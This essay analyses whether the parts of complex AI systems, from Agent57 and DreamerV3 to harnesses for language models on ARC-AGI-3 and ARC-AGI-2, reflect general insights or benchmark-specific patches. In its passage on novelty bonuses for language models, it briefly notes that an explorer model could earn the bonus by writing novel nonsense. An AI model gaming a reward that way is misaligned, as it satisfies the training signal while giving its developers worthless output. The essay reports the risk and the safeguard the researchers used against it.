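A critic who saw band-aids in Agent57 can find more of them in MEME. The agent has 37 listed settings, and several exist only to fix an instability that another change caused. The team tuned the settings on the same eight games it used for the ablations, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Skiing*, *Solaris* and *Surround*. MEME's averages are also lower than Agent57's. Its median was 1,185% after a billion frames, compared with 1,933% for Agent57 after 90 billion.

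The defence is that the four main changes help the network learn faster and more steadily from whatever the agent finds, and don't add new ways to explore or look ahead. If Agent57's curiosity had been a poor way to find rewards in *Pitfall*, faster learning would have helped little. MEME also passed the baseline on all of the other 49 games, none of which were used to tune its settings.

The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for the novelty reward. Agent57 needed so much data largely because of its learning machinery, which DeepMind could replace without giving up the exploration method. But MEME is weak evidence that the method is general. Three of its seven authors had also worked on Agent57, and the team started from Agent57's design and tested the result on the same games. They also trained MEME separately on each game, as DeepMind had done with Agent57. A stricter test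 is what researchers did with Agent57's parts when they weren't trying to improve Agent57.

### DreamerV3 covers more kinds of task

DreamerV3 is a general algorithm from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and *Nature* published it in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The algorithm learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. It then improves its play by practising on short imagined sequences instead of only on real ones.

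The developers used the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, robot control, three-dimensional mazes and *Minecraft*. That required techniques for handling very different signals. One is symlog, which compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3's symlog function turns 100 into about 4.6 and 10,000 into about 9.2. R2D2 and Agent57 compress values for the same reason, but less strongly, turning them into about 9 and 109. Hafner's team tried R2D2's formula for estimating values and found it less effective on average across the domains. Handling values of very different sizes is a general problem, but researchers found a better solution when they looked beyond Atari.

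Another technique rescales the total rewards so that a single exploration setting can work across all tasks. DreamerV3 divides recent totals by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that spread is greater than 1. A game whose totals spread over 5,000 points is scaled down to a spread of about 1. If the spread is only 0.01, the algorithm doesn't rescale the totals, because enlarging them would also enlarge the noise.

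DreamerV3 also has many parts. In ablations on 14 tasks, all of its stabilising techniques helped on average, but each was critical on some tasks and might make no difference on others. Agent57 shows a similar pattern, but DreamerV3's tasks vary far more than 57 games for one console.

*Minecraft* is the most impressive case because the developers used the default settings without tuning them for the game. To get a diamond, a player first has to collect or make 11 other items, such as planks and an iron pickaxe. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations, but only 0.4% of games produced a diamond by the end of training. The agent also got a reward for each of the 12 items, so the search was easier than in *Pitfall*.

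DreamerV3 did badly on the games that Agent57's new parts were for. These are its scores after 200 million frames:

| Game | Human | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 1,852 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,464 | 0 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 26,432 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −29,965 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 5,851 |

The limited practice can't be the whole explanation, since MEME had passed the baseline on *Skiing* by then. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997 for every task, the highest value Never Give Up used when it failed on *Skiing*. The result fits the argument against a fixed discount factor, although DreamerV3 and MEME differ in many other ways.

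Exploration was also a weakness outside Atari. On BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests, DreamerV3 had the best overall score of the methods compared but got only 0.01 out of 1 for exploration. An older agent designed to explore, Bootstrapped DQN, got 0.68.

### MR.Q and parts that suit only one benchmark

MR.Q is a simpler attempt at a general algorithm. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested it on 118 environments from four benchmarks, using the same settings for all of them. Like DreamerV3, MR.Q learns to predict what follows an action, but it uses the predictions only to learn useful features, not to plan or train on imagined experience.

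MR.Q had the best results on two robot-control benchmarks and came slightly behind a specialised algorithm on a third. On Atari it beat DQN and Rainbow after 10 million frames, but DreamerV3 did better with a network 40 times as large. The team changed one part of MR.Q at a time and measured the effect on each benchmark. Two of these parts, multi-step learning and prioritised replay, were also used in Agent57's predecessors.

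| Change to MR.Q | Effect on simulated walking and running | Effect on Atari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn from one reward at a time instead of several | −0.33 | −0.70 |
| Remove prioritised replay and its matching error measure | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Use ordinary squared error to predict rewards | +0.10 | −0.79 |
| Predict one step ahead instead of several | +0.07 | −0.33 |

(An effect of 1 equals the full score of a standard agent on the walking and running tasks, and the human's margin over random play on Atari.)

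Learning from several rewards at once helps on both benchmarks, so its benefit isn't limited to Atari. Prioritised replay has a small effect, which on Atari is within the margin of error. The parts in the last two rows are benchmark-specific tuning. A researcher who looked only at Atari would consider both essential, but might remove them after looking only at walking and running.

Fujimoto and colleagues found little transfer between benchmarks. Agents that led on one set of simulated robots did not lead on another, even though both sets ran on the same physics software. Success on all 57 Atari games is therefore poor evidence of success on other tasks.

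Like DreamerV3, MR.Q has no novelty bonus, and its developers say it is not equipped for hard exploration. Both agents show that an algorithm can handle many kinds of task without Agent57's most distinctive parts. But they haven't made those parts obsolete, because neither offers another solution to hard exploration.

### Where Agent57's parts are used today

The best evidence that the novelty reward works elsewhere comes from *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland. The team put 24 kinds of intrinsic reward into the same DreamerV3 framework and had each agent first explore without trying to earn any task reward. They then tested how well the resulting world model prepared the agent for tasks such as controlling a simulated body or making tools in Craftax, a simplified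 relative of *Minecraft*.

Never Give Up, whose reward Agent57 uses, gave the best results on image-based tasks that built on one another. In Craftax, for instance, a player must gather materials before making a stone pickaxe. Keller and colleagues think the reward helped because its two kinds of memory, one for the current episode and one for all of training, complement the world model's memory. DeepMind gave a similar reason for combining the two kinds.

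On 25 simulated-body tasks, however, several other forms of curiosity reached similar scores, and simple ones often matched more elaborate ones. In Craftax, even the best method reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained directly on the task. Still, the reward shows the second mark of a core insight, because researchers outside DeepMind chose it six years later, used it with a different kind of agent and found it useful on new tasks.

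Other researchers have reused only some of the parts. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (2025) keeps the episodic memory and the features that an agent learns by predicting its own actions. It drops lifelong novelty and the shared value function for the family of policies, to keep the method simple and reduce computation. This suggests which parts the researchers considered essential, but it isn't evidence that the others are useless.

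Random network distillation, which measures lifelong novelty, has spread further. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses it to reward a program for proposing unfamiliar molecules. DeepMind did not invent this technique for Agent57, so its spread is stronger evidence for the usefulness of the original idea than for that of the combination.

Researchers have also applied the method to language models. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, used it to reward unusual solutions to mathematics problems. When they added the bonus directly to a model's ordinary training, its answers became more varied, but its mathematics got slightly worse and it lost some general knowledge. Training rewarded only correct mathematics, so it could not detect or repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

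They got better results by using two models, an explorer and a student. The explorer received the bonus only for correct answers, since otherwise it could earn the bonus by writing novel nonsense. In each round, the researchers used up to 500 of the explorer's good solutions to train the student, which never received a bonus. With the same training budget, this method beat the standard one in mathematics on all three models they tried.

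Agent57 faces a similar conflict between exploring and doing the task well, but its policies for exploring and for scoring share networks. In a language model, sharing could damage years' worth of earlier learning, so Punjwani and Goldblum pass on only the selected solutions. The problem Agent57 addressed has come up again, but its solution would probably not have been enough.

*β-DQN* (2025) also uses a similar meta-controller, which chooses a policy for each episode by comparing recent results and adding a bonus to encourage exploration. It begins with policies that explore widely and later switches to policies that correct mistaken estimates. Its policies differ from Agent57's, which suggests that the controller does not depend on the particular set DeepMind chose. However, β-DQN builds on several earlier controllers, so the idea can't be credited to Agent57 alone.

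### Watson and AlphaFold 2

These later uses weaken the comparison with IBM's Watson, but Watson is still a useful test case for whether systems with many parts tend to fail on other tasks. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is another.

Watson combined more than 100 techniques, according to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010). Some analysed the clue and others searched for possible answers. Dozens of scoring programs then rated each answer, for example on whether it was the right kind of thing or fitted the dates in the clue. A final program learned from old *Jeopardy!* clues how much weight to give each score. IBM's team thought that how it combined the techniques mattered far more than any one of them.

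That process could show how much a part helped with *Jeopardy!*, but not whether it would help a doctor. Watson did pass a fair test of its original purpose in 2011, when it beat two of the show's greatest champions. It had never seen the clues, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

IBM then used the Watson name for medical products, with much less success. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a cancer adviser that it never used to treat patients, according to a University of Texas audit. The audit examined spending and contracts, not the quality of the advice. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors had trained partly on invented patients.

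Watson's record in medicine included some good results. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that Watson for Oncology agreed with a panel of doctors in India on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, though agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients' health improved. IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022. The medical products differed from the quiz program in more than their data, so their failure doesn't prove that each of Watson's original parts was useless elsewhere.

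AlphaFold 2 also has many specialised parts. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the program predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. One part compares related proteins from different species. Another checks distances in groups of three, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A third places the amino acids in space. The program then feeds its answer back through the network several times to improve it.

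Ablations showed that several of these parts contributed to the accuracy. Removing the special attention mechanism alone from the part that places amino acids did little harm. Removing both it and the repeated passes did much more harm, presumably because each could partly make up for the loss of the other.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Biologists have since used its predictions widely.

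In AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, DeepMind simplified the part of AlphaFold that compares related proteins and replaced the part that places amino acids in space. The new version could also predict how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules. As with MEME, replacing parts did not mean the earlier system had been a dead end.

AlphaFold succeeded in science and Watson struggled in medicine mainly because CASP tested the job biologists wanted done, while *Jeopardy!* tested something quite unlike cancer treatment. The number of parts doesn't explain the difference, and neither does performance on new examples, since both systems passed such tests. A quiz answer is short and already written down somewhere, but the best treatment for a patient may be uncertain even after the treatment is over, which makes it hard to train a system or measure its mistakes. AlphaFold could learn from many thousands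 of protein shapes that laboratories had measured.

Agent57 is closer to Watson in this respect, because playing *Pitfall* has no practical use in itself. Its score supports a broader claim only if the parts also work on problems people care about. The novelty reward has begun to do so in research experiments, but there is no comparable evidence for the complete Agent57 system.

### What the record says about the pace of AI

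Agent57's result came in March 2020, earlier than the median forecasts in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which gave a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. DeepMind also exceeded the survey's standard for feasibility by building the agent, since the survey required only that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

The forecasts were rough. Grace explains that the survey asked some researchers for the chance of success by a given year and others for the year when a given chance would be reached. Both groups gave a 50% chance after ten years, but the median answers implied a 90% chance after 15 years in one group and only 60% after 20 years in the other.

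The Atari question was one of 32 about specific tasks. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would become feasible by the dates researchers gave a 10% chance, so one early success doesn't suggest that researchers were generally too cautious. Grace advised waiting for a few more results before concluding much from it.

The survey also set no limit on practice. If it had limited agents to 390 million frames, MEME would have met the condition in 2022, four years before the even-odds date. A limit of two hours of play would have been much harder to meet. With that much practice on 26 games, DreamerV3's median score was 49% of the human level, according to Hafner and colleagues. Another agent, EfficientZero, reached 109%, but under easier conditions. The 26 games also leave out *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Skiing* and *Solaris*.

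## Apply the tests to software built around language models

A language model only turns text or images into text. To have one play a game or repair a program, developers need software, called a harness, that gives it information and carries out its decisions. A model that scores higher with a better harness raises the same question as Agent57 about whether the gain is in the model or in the parts around it.

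### What a harness does

A simple harness for a puzzle game repeats five steps:

1. It sends the model a short instruction, the current screen written out as numbers, and a record of earlier moves.
2. The model reasons about the game and replies with an action.
3. The harness finds the action in the reply and carries it out in the game.
4. It adds the reply and the new screen to the record.
5. When the record grows too long for the model to take in, the harness deletes or shortens part of it.

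The model's weights don't change while it plays, so it loses anything it learns about the game that isn't in the record. Step 5 therefore limits how much the model can learn. More complex harnesses also let the model write and run programs, split the work among several copies of the model, or collect many answers and choose one.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has released two successors to his original grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps their format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and get the answer right within two guesses.

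ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

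An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first four but never finishes the fifth scores 67% for the game.

The baseline is demanding because it comes only from people who finished the level, all on their first attempt at the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

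### Harnesses built for the benchmark

The foundation wanted its official scores to measure how well a model handles something nobody prepared it for, so it ruled out two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system for particular public games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for games of this type, for example by training it on thousands of imitations or putting useful strategies into the harness.

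The foundation also tested how well hand-built harnesses transfer. Researchers built them while looking at three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

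The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. Its own example supports this less clearly, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on. The Duke harness lets the model run programs that search its record of past moves, which is useful in many games. It seems to have carried over to one new game but not to another, much as Agent57's novelty parts made a decisive difference on only a few games.

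*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) describes a harness entered in the competition track, where a freely available model has to play hidden games on one graphics processor within nine hours. The harness turns each screen into a list of objects and computes facts about them, such as which areas are connected. It labels anything it can't compute, such as which object the player controls, as a guess and pairs each guess with a quick test. The system scored 16.53 out of 100, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first milestone.

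Banwait argues that models fail at these games mainly because they misread the screen, not because they plan badly. In one trial per format on an easy level, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it saw the screen as numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 with computed facts and the ability to run code. That is very little evidence, and Banwait's own ablation supports the argument less. The system scored 63.5% on the public games with the computed description and 59.4% without it, so other parts of the system produced most of that result.

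The computed facts were correct on all 23 public games that Banwait had not used while designing the harness, but the guesses about what objects do were right only 6% to 50% of the time. The score was also much lower on the hidden games than on the public ones. The hidden games are harder and Banwait's two scores use different formulas, so tuning may not be the main reason for the gap.

### Two settings that changed the model's memory

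OpenAI questioned the official test in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found two causes of the low score, both in how the harness handled the record.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which left room for at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so the start of a level could be deleted before the player finished it.

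OpenAI changed two settings in its API, the interface through which developers use its models. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the old part of the record instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol still saw each screen as text, so a large gain was possible without the better perception that Banwait considers decisive.

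OpenAI published one score for both settings together, so its experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Their effects may well depend on each other, since retained reasoning fills the record faster, which makes a good way of shortening it more useful.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet replied that harnesses were off limits if they were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported. His distinction is close to the one between a general component and benchmark-specific tuning, and by that standard OpenAI's settings were acceptable.

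The headline's claim was weaker because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, while Sol's 38.3% came from the public ones, which are easier. Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the foundation published results for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest $100):

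| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. With it, Astra had to select what to write in its notes, and only those notes carried forward. The Provider Adapter harness used retained reasoning and compaction, two features that OpenAI designed for its models. Neither harness contained strategies for the games.

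TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If the model does little private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has little of it to retain, which suggests that most of the gain comes from how the adapter preserves the rest of the record.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is hard to interpret because the scoring formula penalizes both extra actions and unfinished levels. An agent would score about 63% if it finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline but usually failed the last level. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that unfinished levels explain most of the gap. A model that forgets what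 it has learned would be most likely to fail on the late levels, which combine everything from the earlier ones.

Astra's 99.9% soon circulated next to Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Both the model and the harness had changed:

| | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
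| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

If we change the model first, the new model adds 55 points and the new harness adds 37. If we change the harness first, the split depends on what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games with the two settings. If its score had tripled there too, to about 23%, the harness would get credit for 15 points and the model for 77. As with Agent57's controller and its high discount factor, the parts work together, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. On either calculation, though, the model accounts for more of the gain.

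OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9% as the limit of what ARC-AGI-3 can measure. It quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, who said that Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The 96% figure came from the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra used about half as many actions per level as the baseline.

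The foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI). When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. In its post on Astra, it added that the games are narrow in scope, always respond the same way to the same action and have fixed goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who challenged claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was AGI, agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the advance seemed genuine. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI could yet say.

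ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions, which is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a final Atari score is. It leaves out other resources, including money. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

In November, scores were still hard to compare when the harness was not stated. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, listed Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 10.4%. Banwait lists the same Gemini model at about 99.9%, but that score is self-reported and comes from the public games with provider-specific settings.

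### When models overtake a system of many parts

Results on ARC-AGI-2 go back further, so they show what can happen to a hand-built system once better models arrive. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that combined three companies' models. For each hard task, it produced 29 candidate answers. Some came from models that were given the grids as text, others from models that were given them as slightly distorted pictures, and the rest from models that wrote programs. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning, and each picked a first and second choice. A first choice earned two points and a second choice one, and the system submitted the two answers with the most points.

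On 3 February 2026, the foundation announced that Land's system had solved 72.9% of the semi-private tasks, the highest verified score so far. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 54.2%. Land also counts an entry at 54.0% as a single model, but it was Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement system by the company Poetiq. GPT-5.2 alone solved 52.9% for $1.90 a task. Land's system solved 20 percentage points more but cost $38.99 a task, about 20 times as much.

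One full run cost about $2,400, so Land could not afford to retrain or rerun every combination, but he measured what the judges added. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public set. Using judges instead of a simple vote among the candidates added seven of those, and letting the judges combine ideas into new answers added one more. Without the judges, the system would have solved about 120, or 72%. Most of its advantage over a single model seems to have come from collecting many varied answers, although the scores for single models come from a different set of tasks.

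Land tuned the system on the public tasks, but it seems to have overfit only mildly. It scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the hidden ones, where it also ran without some of its coding tools. It scored 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks were not used in its design. That result is good evidence that the system transfers to other grid puzzles, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of task.

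Single systems overtook it almost immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by 12 February, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a verified 90.4% for that model the same month. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, a forum comment, Gemini 3 Pro and an earlier version of Deep Think had already far outscored two hand-built agents, by Pang and Berman, in November 2025.

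"Single system" here means only that a customer sends a request and gets an answer, so the result doesn't show that one simple model has made 29 candidates and three judges unnecessary. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that a model may use its own tools behind the API, where outsiders can't see them. Deep Think is a special mode that uses a lot of computation on each problem, and it may well have compared many lines of reasoning internally. Its November version cost $77.16 a task, twice as much as Land's system. Gemini 3.8 Flash is stronger evidence that the candidates and judges are no longer needed. AnotherWrapper lists it at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with a price less than a tenth of Astra's.

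Developers can tune a model to a benchmark, as they can a harness. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation found that the model's reasoning referred correctly to the colours of an ARC grid, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also described how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder suggested that targeted data and reinforcement learning might similarly be the cause. So when a model replaces a harness, the benchmark-specific part may have moved from visible code into the weights.

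A useful technique can also move from outside a model into the model itself. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Outside researchers first applied it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best and most general harness ideas to follow the same route. Land expected his system's lead over its best single model to shrink as models improved, but thought the pattern of generating varied candidates and judging them carefully would outlast the score. A rerun with 2026 models would test this, and the pattern would be worth keeping if the system still beat each of its own models by a wide margin.

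### Pokémon with less help

Pokémon games are a looser comparison. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* with a harness that gave it text read from the game's memory, a map of where it had been, and helper agents for finding routes and solving puzzles. Anthropic's Claude made much less progress in *Pokémon Red* with a harness that gave it less help.

OpenAI reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, with a harness that supplied only screenshots. According to Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose harness, Anthropic reported the same of its Claude Fable 5. The newer models evidently no longer needed the maps and memory readings, so those parts were patches for weaknesses that training later removed.

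As with Atari, the models may have relied on what people have written about the games, so these wins are weak evidence of how they would do on unfamiliar ones. Sol finished *FireRed* but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Prior knowledge or memory could explain the difference. Memory is a possible factor because "vision-only" describes the model's input, not how much of its earlier reasoning the harness keeps.

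### The tests side by side

The tests used on Agent57 separate these harnesses more clearly than their scores do.

| Test | Retained reasoning and compaction | Banwait's harness | Land's system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it could make more general | An agent for many kinds of long task | A player of ARC-AGI-3 games | A solver of grid puzzles |
| Main parts | Two memory settings | Computed facts, labelled guesses, code | 29 candidates, three judges |
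| Headline score | 99.9%, against 62.7% without them | 16.53, against 1.21 for an earlier winner | 72.9%, against 54.2% for the best single model |
| Removing parts | Effect of each setting unknown | Computed description adds 4 points on public games | Judges add 8 of 167 answers |
| Benchmark-specific tuning | Unlikely in the settings, possible in the model | Built for these games | Tuned on public tasks, with a small drop on hidden ones |
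| Different tasks | OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex | Facts carry over to new games, guesses often don't | Works on the older ARC puzzles |
| Later record | In wide use | Too recent to judge | Newer models scored higher within days |

Retained reasoning and compaction do best on these tests, largely because OpenAI developed them for other work before anyone tried them on ARC-AGI-3. Agent57's parts had no such record when DeepMind announced them.

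### The case for counting the harness

The best argument for treating a harness as part of the intelligence is that the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, while Sol and Astra lost most of theirs in the official test. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for. Similarly, if a test wiped the memory in Agent57's recurrent network after every joystick move, nobody would treat the result as the agent's true score.

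A reasonable reply is that the Standard harness lets a model keep notes, and that deciding what to write down tests understanding. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra could keep notes and still scored well below its result with the adapter. But people rarely have to resume a half-finished thought from written notes alone, dozens of times in one game, so the Standard harness is a stricter test than the one the human testers faced.

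General memory should therefore count as part of the system, while a strategy that someone wrote for grid games should not. Chollet's rule makes the same distinction, but outsiders need hidden games to enforce it. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its general-purpose harness, compared with the verified score of 30.2%. If the score held on the semi-private games, the harness would have contributed even more than it did for Astra. Until someone tests this, the score is weak evidence, because replaying human moves gets 100% on the public games.

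The line is harder to draw when the model builds the parts itself. The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen. Engineers would deserve the credit if they had written those programs in advance, but none had seen the problem. Astra devised each new program as a patch after meeting a new difficulty. The foundation still counts PRO-LONG scores as the joint work of model and tools, since its human testers had no computer to program. That is fair for comparing Astra with people, but the ability to write the right patch for an unfamiliar game is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.
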